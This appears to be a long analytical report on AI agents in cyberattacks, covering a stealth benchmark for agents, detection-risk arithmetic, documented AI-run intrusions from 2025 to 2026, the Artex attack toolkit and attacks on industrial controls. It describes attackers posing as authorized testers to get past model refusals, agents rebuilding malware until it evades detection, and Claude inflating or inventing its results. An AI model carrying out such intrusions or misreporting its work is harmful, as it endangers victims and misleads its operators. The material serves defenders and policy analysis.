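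### What AI changes about coordination

If each manager can supervise ten people, an organization of 1,000 hackers needs 100 managers, ten more to supervise those, and one leader. AI agents can do without most of these managers because a program can assign the targets and collect the results, and another agent can check the work. Carlini and colleagues' search for software flaws with Claude Mythos Preview worked in much this way.

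Very large teams of agents already work together on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where they can exchange messages freely. But when agents are inside a victim's network, every message they send out leaves a trace that defenders might find. An attacker could have the agents communicate less, but they would then interfere with each other more often and learn less from each other.

Agents running the same model with the same instructions also tend to try similar commands in a similar order, so once defenders have studied one intrusion, they can search other networks for the same pattern. Human hackers on a team differ in skill, training and taste, so defenders who recognize one member's work may still miss another's.

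### Testing whether agents stay hidden

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tested how well AI agents avoid exposing themselves. Its 14 small simulated services were based on real mistakes that AI agents made during authorized security tests, such as writing a stolen password into a file that the target could read. An agent could solve each task discreetly or in a way that would give it away. The instructions did not mention stealth. Three AI models read the full record of each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had exposed itself.

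Eight models made 771 usable runs. They solved the task cleanly in 43.8% of the runs and solved it but exposed themselves in another 24.5%, so more than a third of the successes were careless. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Solved cleanly | Solved but exposed | Cost per clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.8% | 27.4% | $1.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 39.4% | $0.55 |
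| GLM 5.2 | 50.4% | 36.1% | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.8% | 29.0% | $2.05 |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 34.8% | 6.1% | $0.90 |

Trinity rarely exposed itself, but it solved fewer than half of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor score.

On four of the 14 tasks, no model succeeded cleanly. In one of them, agents reached the goal in 70% of runs, but always by setting up a server that was easy to identify or stayed online too long. This is some evidence that different models share habits. But the same model often handled a task discreetly in one run and carelessly in the next, so a defender could not rely on every copy making the same mistake.

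These percentages are not detection rates, because the simulated services had no security team and the judges saw everything the agent did, whereas a real defender sees only part of it. All three judges agreed in 88% of cases, but they were also among the eight models tested and could share the same blind spots. Some of the rules, such as not experimenting on other people's accounts, matter more to an authorized tester than to a criminal.

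An attacker would probably tell the agents to be discreet, but that may not be enough. Dawson and Wood report that agents in real security tests made indiscreet mistakes even when told not to. AI-driven attacks in late 2026 have also often been noisy.

### How one detection can expose every target

An attacker who uses the same method everywhere takes a risk that grows with the number of targets. If each target has a chance p of detecting the attack, and detections are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of n targets detects it is:

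**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each target independently has a 1% chance of detecting the attack, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for ten targets, 63% for 100, and over 99% for 500. If the first victim to notice publishes what it found, the others can look for the same traces.

The attacker can limit the damage by using different methods for different groups of targets. Suppose that each method costs $5,000 to prepare, and that one detection exposes every target of the same method but no others. For 100 targets, each with a 1% chance of detection, the results would be:

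| Number of methods | Targets per method | Average number of targets exposed | Cost of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 63 | $5,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | $50,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | $500,000 |

Going from one method to ten costs about $840 per additional target that stays hidden, and going from ten to 100 costs about $53,000. The higher price might be worth it to a spy, but not to a criminal who earns a few thousand dollars per victim. AI makes variety cheaper by writing new tools for each group of targets, but defenders may still be able to connect the attacks if the same model uses all the tools in the same way.

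The assumption of independence is unrealistic when many targets use the same security product. In the extreme case, the product either recognizes the method at all 100 targets or misses it at all of them. The chance of any detection is then only 1%, but if it happens, the attacker loses all 100 targets at once. Most real cases fall between this extreme and full independence.

The risk of discovery also grows over time. If a single network has a 1% chance of detecting a spy each month, the chance of discovery within five years is 45%. With 100 such networks, the chance that at least one detects the spy in the first month is 63%. The SolarWinds hackers exploited about 100 organizations, and roughly nine months passed between the first malicious update and FireEye's discovery. That is one discovery in at most 900 network-months of access, or about 0.1% per network per month. The true rate was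 probably higher, since the hackers did not enter all the networks at the start, and one case is weak evidence of what less skilled attackers should expect.

When one target's discovery of an attack exposes the attacks on others, extortionists lose much less than spies and saboteurs who need to keep their access for months. Extortionists reveal themselves anyway when they demand a ransom. If their agents attacked 1,000 companies at the same time and finished within 15 hours, a warning the next day would come too late.

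### Automated defense

Defenders can use AI to find such attacks sooner. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists strengthening systems and improving detection among the ways AI could help. Britain is also planning Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that some agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker does while others defended against them, in some cases without human intervention.

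Dawson and Wood's three AI judges cost about eight cents per run, so automated monitoring looks affordable. A company could use similar models to review suspicious activity, but a real network produces far more data than one test run, and most of it is unrelated to an attack.

Automated defense could also make it riskier for attackers to use the same method on many targets. If a security company can recognize a new method at one customer and update its software everywhere within an hour, it could stop a 15-hour attack at most of its other customers. A human team that takes two days to write a report would be too slow to stop it.

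In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an AI agent gets clear feedback. Defensive work often has no such measure of success, and mistakes can do serious damage. A patch that disables a company's remote access may do as much harm as an attack, and Chismon says company boards would see little difference between the two.

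Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, and that organizations should not wait for AI agents to protect them. Organizations can start with low-risk uses, such as summarizing reports of new threats for human analysts. The NCSC suggests deciding what else to automate by considering how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether someone can reverse the action.

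By these criteria, some quick responses already seem reasonable. Suppose a company lets an AI agent disconnect suspicious laptops, and each day it wrongly disconnects one in every 1,000 of the company's laptops. With 10,000 laptops, ten employees a day would lose their connection until someone restored it. Many companies could accept that during a serious attack, but a hospital could not accept the same error rate for the machines that monitor its patients.

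Chismon's argument is stronger for breaking in than for staying hidden. An agent can usually tell whether an exploit has worked, but it may have no way to know whether anyone has noticed. Defenders sometimes watch an intruder quietly to learn what it is after, so a lack of response doesn't mean the agent's methods are safe to use on the next target.

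## AI agents in real attacks since 2025

AI agents have been breaking into real organizations since at least mid-2025. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, because the attackers in the best-documented cases used its model Claude. An AI company can see which targets an attacker failed to enter, something victims and police can rarely do, but it cannot see work the attacker did without its models.

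### One extortionist and 17 organizations

One criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, without encrypting anything. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operation may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, collected passwords and moved through the victims' networks. It also chose which data to take, used stolen financial records to set the ransom amounts, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal supplied the goals and a file of preferred methods, and claimed to be an authorized security tester. Anthropic did not report what percentage of the work the AI did or whether anyone paid.

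If one person did all this in a working month of 167 hours, each victim took about 10 hours of human labor. The estimates for Conti range from 117 to 1,404 hours. Conti also had to develop its ransomware and negotiate with victims, so AI does not explain the whole gap.

### A state campaign against 30 targets

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the success rate was about 17%.

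The group wrote software that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude. The hacking tools were mostly free, open-source programs. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to exploit a weakness, when to use stolen passwords and which data to take.

In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness and using it to get in, while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Extracting and sorting a database took Claude 2 to 6 hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. At those rates, one person could in theory supervise 18 to 30 such tasks at once.

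In practice, the operators also had to check Claude's claims, because it often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* concludes that this checking slowed the campaign.

### How much the espionage report proves

Critics objected that Anthropic's report on the campaign left out the technical evidence that security companies usually publish, such as the attackers' internet addresses and samples of their code. Without it, other researchers could not search for the same attackers or check Anthropic's account.

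The estimate of 80% to 90% is also hard to check. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests to Claude, but did not publish the calculation. Anthropic could not see how long people spent building the attack software or testing passwords by hand. It believes the group passed its access to other teams for further spying, and the estimate would not cover those teams' work. The human share of the whole operation was therefore probably higher than the remaining 10% to 20%.

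*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says outsiders don't know the campaign's actual impact. It calls the campaign apparently the first publicly known case of AI autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets. But it also says AI helped the attackers exploit existing gaps, such as unpatched systems or default passwords, rather than overcome strong security. A target that still uses default passwords is not well defended in every respect, so the campaign is weak evidence of what AI could do against a careful organization.

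Anthropic had mixed incentives. In the report, it advertised how capable Claude was and argued that defenders need such models, but it also told customers and governments that spies had misused the product for a serious attack. The report is good evidence that a state group used AI agents against real targets, but much weaker evidence of how well the agents performed.

### More operators, similar methods

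Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes technical indicators for several cases, which addresses part of the earlier criticism. The table compares five of these operations with the two from 2025.

| Operation | Operators | Targets | Known successes | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
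| Data extortion (2025) | One criminal | Thousands of systems scanned | Possibly 17 or more organizations | Break-ins, choice of data, ransom notes | Set goals and methods |
| Chinese espionage (2025) | A state-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful | 80–90% of tactical work | Chose targets, approved key steps, checked results |
| Russian espionage (2025–26) | A suspected state group | More than 20 | Email from at least eight organizations, among other thefts | Work at every stage | Made each targeting decision, refined the software |
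| Espionage from Hunan, China (2025–26) | A team that included two students | About 50 | At least three | Unattended reconnaissance and searches for flaws | Developed the tools, took part in intrusions |
| ShinyHunters data thefts (2025–26) | Several criminals | Not stated | Data from about 200 customers of one software provider, among others | Nearly all the work in one theft | Set general goals, extorted victims |
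| Attacks on AI companies (2025–26) | One Russian-speaking criminal or group | About 30 in four days | At least one company's access keys | Reconnaissance and exploitation | Set the scope for each target |
| Political hacktivism (spring 2026) | One person | 42 | At least 14 | Reconnaissance, code review, checking findings | Chose targets, published stolen data |

The political hacktivist broke into a third of the targets. The campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys, so the attacker paid nothing for tokens. If this person also worked 167 hours that month, each successful break-in took about 12 hours, including the time spent on failures. That is close to the 10 hours for the extortionist and about a tenth of the lowest estimate for Conti. Both the 10-hour and 12-hour figures depend on a guess about working hours, but even someone who worked twice as long would have needed far less time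 per victim than Conti.

The Hunan team used AI to search for new flaws around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though some may not have been real or useful.

Anthropic's evidence on the Russian group is consistent with public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the hackers behind the SolarWinds compromise. When a security product detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents rebuilt it until it went undetected. Having to replace detected tools normally slows attackers down. Anthropic warns that attackers who automate this step could now adapt faster than defenders can respond.

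### The attacks of fall 2026

The Chinese group of 2025 had to write its own software to direct the agents, but by fall 2026 attackers could download such software. The best-known package is Artex, which the Chinese security engineer Li Puhua published in summer 2026 as a tool for penetration testing. It connects to almost any language model and directs the model through an attack, from studying the target to copying data. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) reports that even people with minimal computer skills can use it.

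The NCSC reports that AI-driven attacks have increased since September and that organizations in several sectors have suffered incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency names five packages similar to Artex and expects individual tools to come and go. It advises organizations on how to protect themselves in its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

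The FBI warned on November 13 that criminals and states were using Artex (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). Some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on financial institutions in Japan and South Korea caused national scandals. Microsoft said that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Artex in an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other organizations' computers.

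The European Commission detected an attack on October 22 and confirmed it four weeks later. It was the first cyberattack using an AI tool that the EU had reported, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified the tool as Artex.

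The Commission did not identify the attackers, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of the work AI did. Investigators knew of no ransom demand and at first found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data. They later discovered that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of people using EU Academy, a Commission website (Kovacs, 2026, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*).

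On December 5 the FBI widened its warning beyond Artex with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. "Super intelligence" here means AI, a term the agency uses because of an executive order, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). It does not imply that the attackers had unusually powerful models. The FBI named no victims or culprits, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

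Li removed the original Artex code, but this did little to stop its spread. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, found several people still giving it away. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that a search of internet records from June 1 to November 24 found 8,427 Artex control panels open to the internet. About 90% first appeared after GitHub stopped hosting the original on October 8.

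The number of control panels doesn't measure the number of attackers, because some panels belong to researchers and authorized testers, and one user may run several. Greig cites a lower figure of just over 1,600 panels from the security company Censys, which noted that many more could be hidden behind firewalls.

### What people still decide

People still make most of the important decisions. Anthropic found that people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. ThreatRoundup reports that people also picked the targets and supervised the tools in the attacks behind the FBI's latest warning.

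The remaining human work limits how many more targets an operation can attack by using AI. If people still do a tenth of the work on each target, the same staff can attack at most ten times as many targets, however cheap the AI is. If they do a fifth, the limit is five times as many. At the middle estimate of 328 hours for a Conti victim, a human share of 10% to 20% would still mean 33 to 66 hours of work.

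The human share of the work can shrink as an operation grows, because one decision can cover many targets. The Russian-speaking criminal or group that attacked AI companies found one method that worked, then repeated it with small changes against about 30 companies. Attackers have also automated some of the checking that slowed the 2025 espionage campaign. The software used against the AI companies retested each finding to confirm that it gave working access, and the political hacktivist had AI agents check the findings of different models.

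Two OpenAI models also broke into a real organization, Hugging Face, during testing. Because OpenAI ran the test and supplied the computing power, the incident is a poor guide to how much labor or money a criminal operation needs.

### What the attacks cost

Free packages such as Artex reduce the fixed cost in the cost model, because an attacker with access to a model can download one instead of writing software to manage agents. This probably matters most to individuals and small groups. Greig reports that Amazon's security researchers found that Artex helped smaller groups run several intrusion campaigns at once, on a scale they could not manage before.

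Each attempt also costs little. According to the FBI's November alert, the attackers' copies of Artex mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, which are capable and relatively cheap, and refuse few requests that users describe as penetration testing. Even at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of about $11 an hour, three hours of work would cost about $33 in tokens. This estimate is based on a test price, not the recorded cost of a real attack.

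Some attackers do not pay for tokens. Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using Artex to steal keys for AI services, then using those keys to search for more. Such an operation can continue without spending more on models as long as it finds new keys faster than their owners cancel the old ones.

The attackers rarely needed expensive exploits. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses it saw were new, and that standard precautions could have prevented nearly all the attacks. Anthropic found that the attackers in its cases used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing. AI lets attackers look for such weaknesses everywhere with little effort, including in old services and supplier websites that a human attacker might not bother to examine. The FBI says that AI-enabled attackers often combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain control of a system.

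The NCSC considers the current packages that offer these savings noisy and easy to detect. They try many things quickly and set off alarms, which would be a serious problem for a spy who wants to stay for years but matters less to a thief who can finish before anyone responds.

The FBI therefore recommends that organizations let software cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected systems immediately, and have people review those actions afterwards. This gives software more freedom than Chismon's advice that a person should weigh each defensive action, although cancelling passwords and isolating systems are both fairly easy to reverse.

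Defenders can also make attempted attacks more expensive. Researchers at the Danish company Baldur tricked Artex into attacking the computer it was running on, which wasted its user's tokens (Landymore, 2026, *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now?*). Attackers may learn to avoid such traps, and the NCSC warns that future packages could be harder to detect.

### More attacks and more damage

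The evidence that attacks have increased is stronger than the evidence that damage has. The NCSC's "marked rise" refers to the number of AI-assisted attacks, and neither it nor the FBI has published an estimate of the total losses from these attacks. Anthropic expects cheaper attacks to make less valuable targets worthwhile, so the number of attacks could grow much faster than the harm.

Suppose attackers make ten times as many attempts, but their success rate halves and the average loss per victim falls by 80%. The number of successful attacks would be five times as high, but total damage would stay the same. Total damage would rise if the average loss fell by less than 80%.

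Counting every outage during a wave of attacks as damage from AI would exaggerate its effects, because defenders' precautions and technical faults can also cause outages. The European Commission took several services offline as a precaution, so the attackers may not have caused all of the ten days of disruption. Skinner also mentions a series of American technology outages in the weeks before the FBI's December warning. Officials attributed most of them to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident.

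Some cases were serious, however. The ShinyHunters criminals stole more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. A single break-in at a software provider can harm hundreds of its customers. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found, so greater autonomy does not necessarily make an attack more damaging.

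### Which attacks become public

The known cases are a biased sample. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, which probably makes the average criminal using AI look more capable than they are. It also saw only people who used Claude, so it could not see attackers who ran open-weight models on their own hardware. None of its hacking cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

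Noisy attacks are also more likely to be discovered. Suppose attackers carry out 100 noisy operations and 100 quiet ones, and defenders discover half of the noisy ones but only 5% of the quiet ones. Of the 55 operations discovered, 50 (91%) would be noisy. The public record therefore cannot show that AI agents are usually noisy.

Artex sometimes leaves its own name in the traffic it sends, and the FBI has told organizations to look for it. Some of the apparent rise in attacks may therefore come from defenders learning to recognize AI-driven attacks that they would previously have missed or attributed to people. Attackers who use less familiar tools may still go uncounted.

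Selection bias matters less for judging the minimum resources an attack requires. The case of one unusual hacktivist shows that a single person with stolen access keys can enter at least 14 organizations, but it doesn't show how many people are doing so.

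## From network access to physical disruption

Thieves and spies can usually get what they want from an organization's office network. A saboteur who wants to cut off electricity or water must also reach the operational technology that controls the equipment, then disrupt its operation for long enough to matter. Several well-documented attacks show how much work this has taken human attackers. The evidence on how much of that work AI can do is more recent and more limited.

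### Between the office and the equipment

Most utilities keep their office computers and operational technology on separate networks, with only a few systems passing data between them. An attacker has to get through one of those systems or find a mistake in the separation. Such mistakes happen even in networks built to be secure. For example, Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a misconfigured router in Zero Energy.

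Most hackers are unfamiliar with the equipment. A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches machinery on and off. Utilities buy controllers from many manufacturers, keep them for decades and program each one for its site, so a command that opens a valve at one plant may do nothing at another.

Even a command that the controller accepts may have no effect on the plant. *PLCBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents on real controllers, gives three reasons. The command may change something that does not affect the physical process, the controller's own program may overwrite the command, or the command may be too weak to sustain a physical change. If an attacker stops a pump for ten minutes but the tank it fills holds eight hours of water, customers will not notice.

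Many plants also have safety systems, separate controllers that shut down the machinery when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. These systems limit the damage an attacker can do, and staff who can run the plant by hand limit how long a disruption lasts.

An attacker can sometimes cause a physical disruption without reaching the systems that control physical equipment. In May 2021, ransomware hit the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company stopped the pipeline for about five days. The attack required no knowledge of pumps or valves. But Colonial chose to shut down, so an attacker cannot count on another company doing the same, or choose how long the shutdown lasts.

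### Four expensive attacks

| Attack | Known preparation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran (discovered 2010) | Five to ten core developers for about six months, plus testers, managers and spies | Destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | 19 months | About 225,000 customers without power for one to six hours |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | Another 12 months | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity lost for roughly an hour |
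| Triton, Saudi Arabia (2017) | Almost a year inside the networks before reaching the safety system | Two emergency shutdowns of a petrochemical plant |

Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. Based on the security company Symantec's estimate of its developers, and assuming 167 working hours a month, the core programming alone would have taken 5,000 to 10,000 hours. The New York Times reported that the United States and Israel, which most experts believe created Stuxnet, tested it on centrifuges of the same type. Free programming labor could have covered those hours, but it could not have supplied the centrifuges or the Dutch mole.

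Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, concludes that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, but that each side probably saw the benefits of its efforts as about a hundred times the costs. If so, cheaper labor would hardly have affected the decision to attack. It would matter more to a country that could not, at any price, assemble a team capable of such an attack.

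In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, Russian hackers took over the control systems of three electricity distribution companies and switched off substations. The companies restored power within hours by sending crews to switch the substations back on by hand. The hackers returned a year later with more advanced software that could send commands to grid equipment automatically, yet they hit only one substation and the outage was shorter. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, concluded in 2019 that the hackers had also tried and failed to disable devices that protect the grid from damage.

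The table's preparation times for Ukraine come from Maschmeyer and probably include long periods when the hackers were waiting or working on something else. Experience seems to shorten the work. The security company Mandiant estimated that the same group took as little as two months to develop the industrial part of its October 2022 attack, which cut power at a Ukrainian substation.

Triton targeted a safety system, so it could have allowed an explosion or a release of toxic gas, which made it potentially more dangerous than an attack that only stops production. Instead, the safety controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led investigators to the malicious program. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute. The attackers had almost a year of access and a custom program for one model of controller, and they caused two interruptions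 and no known injuries.

### Cheap attacks on exposed devices

Some attackers do not have to cross an office network, because the owner has connected the controller directly to the internet. In November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards began taking over controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics, many of which still had their default password. US agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices, including at least 34 in American water systems.

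The Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, in Pennsylvania, switched one pumping station to manual operation and kept the water flowing. At a small Irish water scheme with the same equipment, fewer than 200 homes lost their supply for two days. The attackers needed no new software flaw and little knowledge of how water systems work. They targeted the devices because an Israeli company made them, so they could not choose which towns to disrupt, and their victims were mostly small.

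The coordinated attack on Poland's energy system on December 29, 2025 combined easy access with a more ambitious aim. It hit 30 wind and solar installations, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million people and also generates power, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national team for responding to cyberattacks. Rescana's *CERT Polska Report* describes how the attackers got in through exposed firewalls of one make, reused passwords, and known flaws, then used destructive programs to disrupt communications and remote control. US agencies noted that the attackers also used default passwords to get into operators' screens and remote controllers (*Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*).

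The Polish attack did not cut anyone's power, and the wind and solar farms kept generating. *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had succeeded. About as many people depend on the plant for heat, and losing heat in late December would have been serious in itself. Britain and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB, so even a state with experienced hackers can reach dozens of sites and fail to stop any of them from producing energy.

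CERT Polska (2026) later disclosed that attackers had also targeted a second heat and power plant that same month. An investigation of more than three months found that the attack had involved a private mobile network, a route that nobody had previously seen attackers use.

These cases suggest that the resources needed to reach industrial equipment are a poor guide to the resources needed to cause lasting harm with it. The essay *Electric Grid Cyberattack* likewise observes that most cyberattacks on critical infrastructure have had little or no impact.

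### AI on a simulated power plant

AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attempt to disrupt the control software of a power plant. It has seven steps, compared with 32 in The Last Ones, but models took longer to complete Cooling Tower, which is another reason not to judge difficulty by the number of steps.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck on the IT sections, so the failure does not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. GPT-5.5 failed in the same part, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

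AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. At the earlier estimate of $425 per 100-million-token run, each completed attack would cost about $1,400. The increase from zero successes to three came from further work on the same model, without a new release.

This result is the best evidence that an AI agent can carry an attack from an office network through to industrial controls without human help. But the model was tested on a small network with no defenders, started with access to it, and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real power plant would have its own mix of equipment, and its staff could respond to strange readings by switching to manual control.

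GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since defeated the better-protected Zero Energy, which has no industrial equipment despite its name. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research division. Newer models would probably do better on Cooling Tower too, since its IT sections stopped the earlier ones, but success on Zero Energy is not direct evidence that they can manipulate a physical process.

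### AI and real water systems

In summer 2025, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, had Claude Sonnet 4 recreate cyberattacks on a physical model of a water treatment plant so that defenders could study them. PNNL estimates that this took three hours instead of multiple weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. If "multiple weeks" means three weeks of one person's work, or 120 hours, Claude did the job 40 times as fast.

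That comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. PNNL first had to build software that let Claude turn plain instructions into actions on the network, and the three hours do not seem to include that work. PNNL also already had the model plant. Anthropic says neither partner could have done the experiment alone. When one of the prepared tools failed, Claude found another way past the obstacle, but the obstacle was a Windows security feature rather than anything specific to water treatment. On the other hand, Sonnet 4 is far less capable than today's leading models.

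In a real attack that got less far, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey in January 2026, during a months-long campaign against Mexican government organizations. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, based on more than 350 recovered files, found that Claude did most of the technical work while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data.

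The attacker had shown no prior interest in industrial systems. While exploring the network, Claude identified one server as a gateway to the utility's operational technology and a valuable target. It then reviewed the manufacturer's documentation and tried many likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the equipment. A Dragos analyst told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had "rapidly interpreted an unfamiliar environment".

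Claude found the gateway within hours of the break-in. Dragos says such mapping usually takes people much longer. Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program for exploring networks and kept improving it during the attack. That saved the attacker labor, but they failed to get past the gateway, which was protected by a single password.

Dragos concludes that current models offer no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and reports that it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. Dragos sells security for industrial networks, so its recommendation that utilities buy better monitoring fits its business. Its low estimate of attackers' abilities is more credible because it does not obviously help Dragos sell anything. However, that estimate is based on attacks seen so far, and the Monterrey case came before the models that finished Cooling Tower.

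### Projections to 2028

The NCSC expects this to change soon. In its annual review of November 2026, it says attackers will "highly likely" use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. On the British government's standard scale, "highly likely" means a chance of about 80% to 90%. The NCSC also expects China, Russia and other states to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by then, and considers China the best placed to use it against infrastructure (Constantin).

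Earlier in the year, NCSC head Richard Horne said it was highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known flaws in the legacy technology of critical infrastructure, as quoted in ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. In *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, RUSI, which hosted the speech, used "likely" instead, which means only 55% to 75% on the same scale. The Record also has "highly likely", so RUSI's wording is probably a loose paraphrase.

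The NCSC does not predict in either projection that AI will cause blackouts. In Britain, critical infrastructure includes hospitals, banks and data centers as well as power stations, and ransomware can cripple any of them through their office computers. An attack on a water company's billing system could fulfil the first projection without interrupting the water supply. The projections are therefore compatible with Dragos's view that attackers lack new industrial skills, and they are much easier to fulfil than a prediction of physical damage.

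### What AI could replace

Of the scarce resources an attacker needs, AI seems most able to supply engineering knowledge. Few criminals understand how a treatment plant works, but much of that knowledge is in textbooks and manufacturers' manuals, and Claude could apply some of it in Monterrey without guidance from the attacker. Writing code for unfamiliar devices also seems to take much less work now. Both kinds of help matter most to groups that have skilled hackers but no engineers.

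Test equipment is harder to replace. An attacker without a test plant has to experiment on the target, where a mistake may trigger a safety shutdown that ends the operation, as happened with Triton. Feedback can also be slow. An AI agent can quickly tell whether an exploit has worked, but the effects of a command on machinery can take hours to appear.

How much equipment an attacker needs depends on the goal, since switching off a substation takes less testing than damaging a turbine. *PLCBench* connects real controllers to a simulated physical process, so a tester does not always need the whole plant. A criminal group can afford a controller, and AI could help build the simulation. But the simulation is only useful if it behaves like the target, which is hard to check when the target's equipment, like Iran's centrifuges, cannot be bought on the open market.

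AI agents can read some site-specific data with little effort, because utilities often keep engineering drawings and maintenance records on their office networks. But the drawings may be out of date, and small details of an installation, which manuals don't record, can matter a great deal. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a mobile router at one Polish wind farm that met all of the grid operator's requirements. Those requirements didn't cover the router's administration page, though, and the installer had connected the router to a part of the wind farm's network behind a firewall that the attackers controlled.

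AI also cannot shorten the wait for the right moment to attack. A state may want a power cut to coincide with an invasion, and an attack on a heating plant does most harm in winter. Until then the attacker has to keep its access, as Volt Typhoon has done at American utilities, and the owner may replace or reconfigure equipment in the meantime. AI agents could check for such changes and update the plan, but each check risks discovery.

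### Many sites at once

A power grid normally has enough spare capacity to survive the loss of its largest generator, so an attacker who wants a wide blackout usually has to disable several important sites at once. Doing so also slows recovery. If a utility has ten repair crews and each needs two hours to restore a substation, the utility can restore ten substations in two hours but needs ten hours for 50.

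Attacking many sites takes a lot of labor when the sites differ, because the attacker has to study each one. Suppose an attacker spends 5,000 hours on general tools and 10,000 hours preparing for one site. If the other sites are nearly identical, each takes only another 500 hours. The table shows the human labor needed for 20 sites, and how much remains if AI does 80% of the site-specific work.

| 20 sites | Without AI | With AI |
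|---|---|---|
| All different | 205,000 hours | 45,000 hours |
| Nearly identical | 24,500 hours | 8,900 hours |

In this example, attacking 20 identical sites without AI takes less labor than attacking 20 different sites with AI. Whether utilities use the same equipment in the same way could therefore matter as much as how capable the attacker's AI is.

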